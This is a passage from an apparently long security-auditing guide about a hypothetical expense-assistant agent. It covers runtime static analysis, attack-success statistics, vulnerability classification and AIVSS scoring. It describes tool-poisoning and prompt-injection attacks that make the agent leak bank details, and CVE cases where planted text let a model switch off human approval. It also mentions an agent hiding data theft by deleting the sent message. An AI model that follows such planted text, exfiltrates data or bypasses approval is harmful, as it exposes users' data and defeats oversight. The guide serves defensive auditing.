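A skill scanner checks what the agent loads, but the program that loads it may also have flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) audits this program in OpenClaw. The paper uses "runtime" to mean the program around the model, which builds prompts, dispatches tool calls, loads skills and checks permissions. In the expense assistant, this is the host program. The paper's method, ClawAudit, is static analysis, which examines the runtime's code without running it.

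The researchers started from STRIDE, a standard list of threat types, and asked where untrusted data enters OpenClaw, what powerful operation it can reach and which component should stop it. They arrived at five categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the expense assistant's host.

| Category | Typical weakness | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Untrusted text enters the prompt or memory as if it were trusted | The host copies a folder name into its standing instructions |
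| Tool and skill execution | Text from the model or user controls a file path, a command or the loading of a skill | The host builds a shell command from an invoice number |
| Permission and isolation | A tool or skill can reach more than its task requires | A skill for formatting reports can read every file in the clerk's account |
| Network and communication | The program sends requests or writes logs without checking their contents | An error message contains the mail token |
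| Authentication and authorization | The program fails to check who is making a request | Another program on the computer can approve a tool call |

A marketplace audit would miss these weaknesses because they are in OpenClaw, not in the skill. A reviewer could read all of a harmless skill and correctly approve it, while OpenClaw's loader ran the skill's set-up code before checking permissions. Some of the flaws don't involve a skill. One published advisory describes how OpenClaw put the name of a working folder into the model's instructions, so an attacker who controlled the name could insert text there.

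Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, another code scanner. They derived these from 229 OpenClaw security advisories published before April 2026 and tested them on 217 later ones. Semgrep's recall rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's rose from 13.8% to 75.1%. The rules worked on flaws that the researchers hadn't seen when writing them, but the scoring was generous. A scanner received credit for any alert in a file that the eventual fix changed, even if the alert concerned something else, which favors rules that raise many alerts.

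The new rules also produced many false alerts when the researchers scanned OpenClaw's full code as it stood in June. Semgrep raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL raised 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged 6 of the 50 (12%) correct. All six came from narrow rules, and the rules that raised the most alerts produced no correct ones in the sample. An alert counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes. Nobody had to exploit the code, so even these six would be only candidate findings.

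Rules of this kind also often miss flaws that depend on what the developers intended. Code with one address missing from its list of forbidden web addresses looks the same as code with a complete list. Zhang, Li and colleagues found at most half of the advisories about such lists, compared with 13 of 15 about a file-system flaw with a recognizable form in code. An auditor would need a written policy, or knowledge of how the company uses the agent, to notice the missing address.

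### Reporting results that vary between runs

The expense assistant's model might act on a planted sentence in one run and not in the next, so a single test can miss a real weakness. Even if the attack succeeds, one test doesn't show how often it works.

Suppose the auditor sets up a copy of the expense assistant with the clerk's model version, prompts and settings. The invoices are fake, and each contains a marked bank account number that appears nowhere else. All calls and emails go to test servers. The auditor tries two poisoned versions of the currency description. One asks for payment details in an extra parameter, and the other contains a false rule about email recipients. The invented results might look like this:

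| Item | Extra parameter | False email rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Description and schema of `convert_currency` | Description of `convert_currency` |
| Definition of success | The marked account number reaches the test currency server | An email reaches an address the clerk did not name |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, reasoning mode, "always allow" on | The same |
| Runs | 20, with different invoices and requests | 20, with different invoices and requests |
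| Successes | 12 | 0 |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 39% to 78% | 0% to 16% |
| Successes with the original description | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Status | Validated | Candidate |

A confidence interval shows which underlying success rates fit the results reasonably well. Twelve successes in 20 runs suggest a rate of 60%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be 45% or 70%. The auditor should report both the count and the interval.

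The false email rule never worked, but the auditor cannot report a rate of zero. If an attack has a true success rate of *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no successes in 20 runs is (1 − *p*)^20. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

At 95% confidence, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. A busy clerk might make 25 requests in a week, and at that rate the chance of at least one successful attack among them is about 98%. Lowering the upper limit below 5% requires 59 runs with no successful attack, and lowering it below 1% requires 299.

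The 14% is a one-sided limit, which bounds only how high the rate could be. The table gives 16% because it uses a two-sided Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works with small samples. The more familiar formula adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this interval shrinks to zero width when every run has the same result, as here, which wrongly suggests certainty. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results. Resampling 20 failures can only produce more failures. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

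Arawjo also found that scoring results with a language model can create false findings, even when the model usually agrees with human judges. The marked account number avoids this problem because a simple program can check whether it arrived.

The formula assumes independent runs. If the auditor repeats one request 20 times with the model's randomness turned down, the runs may be nearly identical and provide little more information than one. Varying the invoices and requests helps, but if all 20 runs use the same planted sentence, the interval applies only to that sentence.

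An attack success rate also applies only to the place where the text entered. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical attack text in either a tool's description or its output and tested 13 models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 74.6% of the time in descriptions and 8.8% in outputs, while GPT-4.1 followed it 6.8% of the time in descriptions and 54.9% in outputs. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that was safer in one position was not the safer one in the other. A company that chose GPT-4.1 for the expense assistant because it resisted poisoned descriptions could therefore be more exposed to attack text in an exchange-rate result.

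To validate a finding, the auditor needs only one properly recorded violation that the planted text caused. Requiring a majority of runs to succeed would be too strict. Pourleyli and colleagues ran their exploit tests five times and used a majority vote to smooth out variation between attempts. That suits ordinary code, which usually behaves the same way each time, and it filters out a testing model's occasional mistakes. But if an attack on an agent succeeds in one run out of five on average, it would pass the vote only about 6% of the time, and it would still soon succeed against a clerk who uses the agent every day.

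CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, shows how much repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. CAISI tested five malicious tasks against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% after 25 attempts. CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and an average could hide a rare but very damaging attack.

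### Attackers who adapt

The 14% limit applies to repeats of the same test. A real attacker can study the failures, rewrite the planted text and try again, so the next attempt isn't a random draw from the same set. More runs of the old text would narrow the interval but wouldn't make it a better guide to the rewritten text.

CAISI worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to compare existing attacks with attacks developed for a specific model. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Treating the 11% as an upper limit on the risk would have been a serious mistake, however precisely it was measured.

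Newer models resist many known attacks better, but determined people can still get attacks to work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, although some failed far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often also worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less common. An auditor with little time could therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a resistant model.

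No standard number of attempts makes such a search complete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to choose the number of trials by weighing statistical power against cost, but it does not cover adversarial testing. For the false email rule, the auditor should record how many different wordings the testers tried, how long they spent adapting them and whether they could see the host's instructions and defences. If the testers tried only one wording, the auditor should report only that this wording failed in 20 runs against this version of the agent.

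## How is a finding classified?

In the invented tests, the expense assistant sent a marked account number to the test currency server in 12 of 20 runs, so the auditor has one validated finding to classify. The label "tool poisoning" describes how the attacker got in, but the company also needs to know what to repair. Two different faults could need repair. The host accepted a changed description that nobody had reviewed, and nothing limited where invoice data could go.

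### Four labels for one finding

The auditor can avoid this ambiguity by labelling the attack, the weakness, the impact and the failed control separately. The failed-control label names the safeguard that should have prevented the harm and records whether it was missing, switched off or bypassed.

A missing safeguard is also a design error, so weakness and failed control overlap. Recording the failed control separately is still useful because it shows whether the company needs a better provenance check or better runtime enforcement.

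Published vulnerability records show why one label can't replace the others. CWE-1427 is the weakness type for programs that mix outside text into a model's prompt. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists a flaw of this type in GitLab, a software development platform. Untrusted text in GitLab's AI code review could let a logged-in user see information from projects they had no right to view. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the same label to a flaw in Vibe-Trading, a trading agent, through which instructions planted in a document or web page could run commands with administrator rights.

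The GitLab and Vibe-Trading flaws have the same weakness label, but the GitLab flaw exposes some data, while the Vibe-Trading flaw can give an attacker control of the system. Vibe-Trading also ran the model's commands without an approval step or a list of permitted commands. The missing safeguards are described only in the record's written summary, so a search by label would not find them.

### What the public schemes classify

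Auditors can take labels from several public schemes, which describe different things.

| Scheme | Publisher and status | What an entry describes | Entries that matter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP, December 2025 | A broad risk to AI agents | ASI01, ASI02, ASI04 |
| MCP Top 10 | OWASP, beta | A broad risk to systems that use MCP | MCP03, MCP04 |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP, revised August 2026 | A broad risk to any application built on a language model | Prompt injection (LLM01 in the 2023 and 2025 editions) |
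| ATLAS | MITRE, a US non-profit research organization | A technique for attacking AI systems | AML.T0051 |
| CWE | MITRE | A type of weakness | CWE-862, CWE-1426, CWE-1427 |

OWASP wrote the agentic list because its earlier work had covered agents only in part. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, recall that the project had already discussed "excessive agency" but wanted to examine the security of agents in more depth. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarizes the entries, including these:

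- ASI01, agent goal hijack: injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans.
- ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation: the agent misuses legitimate tools because of unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool output.
- ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: an attacker compromises third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries or update channels.

All three entries fit the expense assistant. The intruder tampered with a vendor's tool (ASI04), the planted sentence changed the agent's goal (ASI01), and the agent combined `read_invoice` with `convert_currency` to leak the data (ASI02). The entries overlap because they describe different parts of the same attack.

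Real incidents raise the same difficulty. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use an exploit of GitHub's MCP server as their example of ASI04, the supply-chain category. The NSA describes what appears to be the same case but stresses the blanket access that users had granted. Described that way, the case would fit ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, at least as well. A company that filed the incident only under supply chain might vet its servers more carefully but leave the blanket access in place.

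The MCP list has a similar overlap between MCP03, which is tool poisoning in OWASP's broad sense, and MCP04, which is software supply chain attacks and dependency tampering. OWASP describes MCP04 as a compromised dependency that changes the agent's behaviour or introduces a backdoor. The currency server is a dependency in the ordinary sense, so either entry could apply. MCP03 is more specific here because the intruder changed a tool's text, not a software package.

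The auditor should give an entry's edition and name along with its number. The MCP list is in the third of five planned phases, and its entries could change before the final release. Numbers in the LLM list have already changed meaning. For example, LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 edition and excessive agency in the 2025 edition.

ATLAS covers only what attackers do. Its entry for planted instructions is AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection. The reference page *Prompt Injection* lists six CWE weaknesses alongside that technique, including code injection and improper encoding of output. An ATLAS label can therefore help a company compare attacks, but it doesn't identify the fix.

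### CWE's entries for AI

CWE describes weaknesses in all kinds of software and hardware. In version 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, MITRE added view 1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, which lists the weaknesses that matter most for AI. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue, only four of which are specific to AI. The other 13 are familiar software errors, such as command injection and running a program with more privileges than it needs.

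These entries bear most directly on the expense assistant:

- CWE-1427, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting: the product builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1426, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output: the product does not adequately check a model's output against the intended security, content or privacy policy.
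- CWE-862, Missing Authorization: the product does not check whether someone or something may access a resource or perform an action.

A poisoned description may not belong under CWE-1427, though that seems the natural label. MITRE's *CWE-1427* recommends checking that the error lies in how the product builds the prompt. A different entry may be needed if the product took text from a third party that it should not have trusted. This can happen in indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in content the agent reads. *CWE-1427* also describes "prompt injection" as an attack-oriented term that people use whether the cause is this weakness or another.

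CWE-1426 seems to fit the missing limit on invoice data even better, since a proposed tool call is a form of model output. GCVE's *CWE-1426* lists a close precedent in which the workplace chat program Mattermost did not restrict which internet domains its model could ask to contact, so an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data. But MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages using the entry for real vulnerabilities. GCVE reproduces the reasons, which are that the entry may change substantially and that people often misinterpret it. In July 2026, GCVE listed only three vulnerabilities under it.

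MITRE acknowledges in a note to view 1448 that, as of version 4.20, it is "still difficult to distinguish" common AI attacks from the weaknesses that underlie them. Much recent research has focused on the attacks or on describing how AI systems are built. MITRE adds that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately involve weaknesses found in most kinds of software.

The distinction is hard to draw for the expense assistant, whose model followed an instruction in a tool description. One auditor might record this as an attack and another as a weakness in the model. Both would be accurate, but the company can't patch the model to always tell good instructions from bad ones. A more useful weakness label names an error the company can fix, such as a missing check before data leaves.

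### What CWE 5.0 changed

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. Much of the announcement in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) covers how the catalogue stores information. An entry can now specify the behaviour, resource or technology it focuses on. MITRE can mark two entries as overlapping, and AI has its own life-cycle phases. For example, CIRCL lists training as an AI phase in which CWE-1427 can arise.

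These features could help MITRE separate attacks from weaknesses, but the main AI entries changed little. According to MITRE's list of differences between the two versions, the only major change to CWE-1427 was in its examples. MITRE revised some of the notes on CWE-1426 but not its mapping advice, so mapping to it is still discouraged. View 1448 is not on the list, so its statement about attacks and weaknesses is unchanged.

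The most useful change for agents is to CWE-356, an entry that dates from 2006. GCVE's *CWE-356* preserves the old version, "Product UI does not Warn User of Unsafe Actions", which covered missing warnings in a user interface. MITRE's *CWE-356* is now called "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". It covers a product that should get a person's authorization for a security-critical action but does not properly consult that person or a stand-in, such as an approval dialog or a preset policy.

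MITRE added "human-in-the-loop" as an alternative term, along with examples from AI coding tools. In one, an agent could rewrite its own MCP configuration without asking the user, which led to code execution. MITRE also changed the entry's parent from Information Loss or Omission to Improper Authorization, so a company that groups its findings by parent should record which CWE version it used.

An auditor who looks only in view 1448 could miss CWE-356, because MITRE's page for that entry doesn't list either of the view's two groups among its memberships.

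### A consent failure with a prompting label

Amazon Strands Agents Tools is a package of ready-made tools for AI agents. *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), a bulletin published on 3 August by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a flaw in the package's tool for running operating-system commands. The tool was supposed to ask a person to approve each command, but the model could control a setting that turned approval off. Planted text could therefore lead the model to run a command without anyone's approval. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.8.0.

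| Label | The Strands flaw |
|---|---|
| Attack | Prompt injection, for example through content that the agent reads |
| Weakness | The model could change a security setting that belonged to the operator |
| Failed control | Human approval, which the attacker could bypass |
| Impact | An attacker could run any command on the agent's computer |

The public record, as GCVE reproduces it, has one weakness label, CWE-1427. The label is defensible because the attack depends on text that misleads the model. But it directs attention to the prompt, while the control that failed was the approval step. A developer who relied on the label might filter the incoming text but leave the model able to change the setting. The record's title and summary mention the bypassed approval step, but a program that sorts records by CWE number would not use them.

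The record's impact field is meant to describe the harm, but it contains "Command Injection", the name of an attack from CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns.

AWS could not have chosen the new version of CWE-356, which appeared almost three months later, but it did have authorization labels available. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-9255* describes a similar flaw in Kiro CLI, another AWS product, that let an attacker bypass the approval prompt and run tools. That flaw is classified under CWE-862, an authorization label.

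Other records for the Strands package vary in the same way. In each of the following, the model could control something the operator should have controlled.

| Record | What the model could control | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18733 | Whether a person had to approve a system command | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Whether a person had to approve Python code | The wording of CWE-1427 |
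| CVE-2026-115415 | Whether a tool masked passwords and keys | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-18394 | How a tool routed its web requests | Incorrect authorization |
| CVE-2026-15746 | Which server a tool connected to | Server-side request forgery |

AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) came out three days before the bulletin on system commands, but it classifies its flaw as an authorization error. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-15746* classifies its flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server contact an address the attacker chose. With this flaw, the tool could send the operator's stored key to the wrong server. These labels aren't wrong, but an analyst who searched for CWE-1427 would miss both records and might not notice the package's recurring design error.

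AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) attributes the Python tool's flaw to improper neutralization of input used for prompting. The fix, however, was to make the tool read the approval setting only from the operator's own configuration, which shows that the error lay in where the tool read that setting. Planted text might still mislead the model, but the model could no longer switch off approval. Five records from one package can't show how common such mismatches are across the industry, but they do show that a CWE number alone may point to the wrong repair.

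### The expense-assistant finding

The auditor can describe the expense-assistant finding in two ways. The attack and impact are the same in both, but the weakness and the failed control differ.

| Label | As an unreviewed change to a description | As a missing limit on invoice data |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Tool poisoning through a rug pull (MCP03, ASI04, AML.T0051) | The same planted text, which leads the agent to misuse legitimate tools (ASI01, ASI02, AML.T0051) |
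| Weakness | The host accepts new third-party text without checking it (closest entry: CWE-829) | The host does not check whether an account number may go to the vendor (CWE-862) |
| Failed control | Review of changed descriptions: missing provenance check | Rule on where account numbers may go: missing runtime enforcement |
| Impact | Disclosure of suppliers' bank details | Disclosure of suppliers' bank details |
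| Who makes the repair | The staff who approve servers | The developers of the host program |

GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, under both CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere). When someone opened a malicious code repository in Theia, the repository could replace the AI's standing instructions. The currency description likewise brings outside text into the agent as guidance. But CWE-829 is mainly about code, so the auditor should explain the choice in a sentence and not rely on the number alone.

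CWE-862 also needs some explanation, because the host checks that the clerk has approved the currency server but not whether that server should receive a bank account number. The finding should therefore state the missing rule so that the host's developers know what to check. For example, the rule could be that account numbers may go only to destinations on a list kept by the company.

CWE-356 fits less well here than it would for the Strands flaw. The clerk chose "always allow", and under MITRE's definition a preset policy can stand in for the person. The host checked and followed that policy. Nobody bypassed it, though the auditor may well object that it was too broad.

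### The case for a single root cause

Giving each finding a single root-cause label makes the totals add up and lets a company see which errors are becoming more common. MITRE's yearly Top 25 ranks the most dangerous weaknesses in this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* highlights the growing importance of identity, authorization and access control in the 2025 list. A single label also makes ownership clear, because a finding that belongs to two teams can be delayed while each expects the other to act.

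These counts are reliable only if the labels are accurate, however. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427. One concerns how the IBM i operating system calls a software library and has no apparent connection with language models. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* includes an equally unrelated flaw in building-control software from Johnson Controls. Both may have been meant for CWE-427, which covers errors in where a program looks for its files. CIRCL's list also combines a chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions with agents that run an attacker's commands, so a rising total would not show which of these problems was growing.

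Ownership is a stronger argument, but the theft in the expense assistant example has no single root cause. Either a review of the changed description or a limit on where account numbers could go could have prevented it. If the auditor named only the unreviewed change, the host's developers would have nothing to fix, and another source of planted text could exploit the missing limit. Naming only the missing limit would leave the staff who approve servers accepting changed descriptions.

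A flaw can have more than one label in public vulnerability records. For example, CIRCL labels a flaw in Kiro Web, AWS's online coding agent, as both operating-system command injection and improper prompting. The auditor can do the same and assign each weakness to one team, which keeps responsibility clear when a finding involves more than one error.

Using more labels takes more time and gives auditors more to disagree about. The auditor can limit both problems by using public identifiers for the attack and the weaknesses, and describing the failed controls and the impact in plain words. In its totals, the company would count this as one finding with two weaknesses, and it would close the finding only when both teams had finished their repairs.

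## How is severity scored?

The finding about the expense assistant now has labels for its attack, weaknesses, impact and failed controls, but the company can't tell from these how urgently to fix it. Many security teams start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) raises that score according to how autonomous and capable the agent is.

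### What a CVSS base score measures

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS. In version 4.0, an assessor fills in eleven base metrics. Five describe what the attack requires: the attacker's location, the complexity of the attack, any special conditions, the attacker's privileges and any action by a user. The other six describe harm. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none. The assessor does this once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and once for subsequent systems, which are any others the attack affects.

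According to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), the calculator assigns each combination of these ratings to one of 270 groups and looks up the group's score in a table. It then lowers the score if the flaw is milder than the worst case in its group.

A base score measures severity, and FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using it alone to assess risk. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and how a particular company has set up its software. Assessors can add threat and environmental metrics to cover these, but NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, publishes only base assessments. A score is labeled CVSS-B if it uses only the base metrics and CVSS-BTE if it uses all three groups.

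Rating the two kinds of system separately suits agents because the harm often happens outside the flawed program. In the expense assistant, the flaw is in the host, but the stolen bank details come from the invoice server, which works as designed. CVSS 3.1 had a single metric, Scope, for whether harm spread beyond the flawed system. With version 4.0, the auditor can record little or no damage to the host and a high loss of confidentiality in the invoice system. OWASP advises assessors to consider every system a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated authority and messages to other agents. For the expense assistant, that includes the clerk's mailbox.

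The boundary of the vulnerable system is not always obvious. One auditor might include only the host, while another might also include the company's invoice and mail servers. In the forum thread *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a developer of the wiki software XWiki noted that the project's security policy gave no guidance on this. The auditor should therefore state the boundary and list all the metric values so that others can check the score.

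CVSS also has no metric for how easily planted text can redirect a model, or for the extra harm tools can do in combination, as `read_invoice` and `convert_currency` did here. AIVSS tries to account for factors like these.

### How AIVSS raises the score

Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It was still the latest version in early December. Its two equations are:

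AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount by which the agent's capabilities raise the CVSS score. In the first equation, AARS is a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The fraction is larger for an agent with more of the ten risk factors.

OWASP reasons that an agent's capabilities multiply the harm a technical flaw can do. Its example is a database flaw that scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool. The same flaw is worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

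The assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column below applies the scale to the expense assistant.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Expense assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1: "always allow" is on |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority | 1: reads all invoices and can email anyone |
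| Language | Takes structured inputs only | Uses natural language for search and answers | Natural language drives tool calls and plans | 1: the clerk's request and tool descriptions drive calls |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1: invoices, descriptions and results all shape its calls |
| Non-determinism | Behaves predictably | Varies within strict guardrails | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | 1: the attack worked in 12 of 20 runs |
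| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1: the log omits tool descriptions |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions | 0.5: session only |
| Identity | Fixed | Limited changes, such as one identity per tool | Takes on roles or crosses customer boundaries | 0.5: a separate credential for each server |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0: works alone |
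| Self-modification | Cannot change itself | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0: cannot change itself |

The factors add up to 7.0. They describe this finding, so the auditor would score them again for a different flaw in the same agent. In OWASP's example of a compromised code library, the language factor is 0 because that attack doesn't depend on natural language.

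The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to the maximum, because prompt injections are often plain text and AI can help turn a published example into an attack. The auditor has a working exploit from the tests, so 0.97 applies.

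Assume that the finding has a CVSS base score of 6.0. The calculation is then:

AARS = (10 − 6.0) × 0.70 × 0.97 = 2.716

AIVSS = (6.0 + 2.716) × 1.00 = 8.716, which rounds to 8.7

AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The agent's capabilities therefore raise this finding from Medium to High.

The auditor should start from CVSS-B. If the CVSS score already included exploit maturity, the AIVSS threat multiplier would count it again. Environmental metrics that reflect the company's controls would similarly overlap with the AIVSS mitigation factor.

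### Evidence for mitigation

The mitigation factor lowers the score when controls reduce the danger. Suppose the company adds the missing rule on where account numbers may go.

| Mitigation | Factor | What the auditor would need | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | No evidence, since this is the default | 8.7 (High) |
| Partial | 0.83 | The configuration, and test records in which the rule stops the original attack but some gaps remain | 7.2 (High) |
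| Strong | 0.67 | Records of attackers who adapted to the rule and still failed, a test in which the host refuses the call when the checking program crashes, and proof that the clerk's host enforces the same rule | 5.8 (Medium) |

The evidence column applies OWASP's general definitions to this example. Strong mitigation must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real conditions. Where applicable, it must also block the action if the control fails.

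The requirements for partial mitigation are less clear. OWASP defines it to include controls that nobody has validated against a realistic attack, but also tells assessors to assume no mitigation by default until they demonstrate effective, validated controls. Under the looser reading, the company could lower its score by 17% with a rule it had never tested. An auditor who wants the score to rest on evidence should require at least one successful test before using 0.83.

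OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as a consensus judgment and says it will adjust the number as companies report how well their controls work. It justifies the floor by arguing that no control can remove all the risk from agents' unpredictable behaviour.

That argument concerns the agentic part of the score, but the factor also reduces the technical part. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 10 falls to 6.7 with strong mitigation, so no strongly mitigated finding can rank above Medium. In the expense assistant, the mitigated score of 5.8 is lower than the original CVSS score of 6.0, although OWASP calls CVSS the "baseline risk floor". If the factor applied only to the uplift, the score would be 7.8, still High.

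Reducing the technical part somewhat is reasonable because a rule that blocks the theft makes the underlying flaw harder to exploit. But a control that stops nearly every attack receives the same one-third reduction as one that barely qualifies as strong.

The factor also doesn't show which layer of control lowered the score. Either a review of changed descriptions or the rule on account numbers could lower the score to 5.8 if the auditor judged it strong, and adding the other would not lower it further. The auditor should therefore name the control and the evidence for it beside the score.

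### How far to trust the number

AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 8 to 9. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores across findings and to treat findings in the same band as equally urgent, so a 9.4 and a 9.7 have the same priority.

This advice limits how well AIVSS can separate findings, because the formula pushes many of them into the top two bands. With the expense assistant's factors and no mitigation, the formula simplifies to:

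AIVSS = 6.79 + 0.321 × CVSS

A flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 would score 7.1 on AIVSS, in the same band as the bank-details finding. Similarly, OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, covering all four bands, but their AIVSS scores put seven in Critical and three in High. These examples illustrate serious risks and assume no mitigation, so an ordinary set of findings might spread out more. A company with several highly autonomous agents could still find almost all its findings rated High or Critical.

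Auditors may also disagree about the factors. Another auditor might give the expense assistant 0.5 for tools because its invoice access is read-only. That would lower the score by about 0.2 and leave the rating at High. But two half-point increases in other factors would raise the score to 9.1, which is Critical.

The severity rating in one of OWASP's own examples depends on how one factor is scored. An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals, and the flaw scores 2.1 under CVSS but 7.1 under AIVSS. The example gives self-modification a full point because the assistant updates its own goals, but the scoring table reserves a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. With half a point, the example would score 6.7 and drop from High to Medium.

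The formula also does not include how often an attack succeeds. The expense-assistant finding would score 8.7 whether the attack worked in 12 of 20 runs or in only one. An untested candidate could get the same score, since 0.97 is the default multiplier. The auditor should report the number of successful runs and the finding's status as well as the score.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades the worst action an agent took during a recorded run. The highest grade covers actions such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the sent message to hide the theft. One defence had no reported successful attacks, but the scale revealed that the agent had still leaked data across a boundary. The grade describes what happened in one test, so it could support an AIVSS score but wouldn't show the worst that the flaw might allow.

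### Why the version matters

AIVSS v0.5 used a different formula:

AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × threat multiplier

In that version, AARS was the sum of the ten factors. OWASP chose an average to give equal weight to the technical flaw and the agent around it. It also wanted a simple, transparent formula that kept the result between 0 and 10.

Averaging can lower the score of a serious flaw. In the table below, the v0.8 score for mandate replay was recalculated with the original factor sum of 4.0.

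| Case | CVSS | AIVSS v0.5 | AIVSS v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense assistant | 6.0 | 6.3 (Medium) | 8.7 (High) |
| OWASP's tool misuse example | 9.4 | 8.7 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |
| Mandate replay | 8.9 | 6.3 (Medium) | 9.3 (Critical) |

Mandate replay means reusing a signed payment authorization. The case comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a study of Google's protocol for payments by AI shopping agents. The comparison is approximate because versions 0.5 and 0.8 use slightly different factors. For example, v0.5 included goal-driven planning, while v0.8 has natural language instead. The multiplier for a theoretical flaw also fell, from a suggested 0.91 in v0.5 to 0.50 in v0.8.

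Aviv and colleagues published their study in August 2026, five months after AIVSS v0.8 came out, but still used v0.5. They added a mitigation factor that v0.5 lacks, but set it to 1.0, so it didn't affect their scores. A reader who saw only "AIVSS 6.3" could easily think a finding was Medium when it would be High or Critical under v0.8. The auditor should therefore report the version and all the inputs with the score.

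Scores can differ just as much between methods. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, a separate method from AIVSS. The OWASP ratings were usually higher, with six threats rated Critical compared with none under CVSS.

### From a score to a decision

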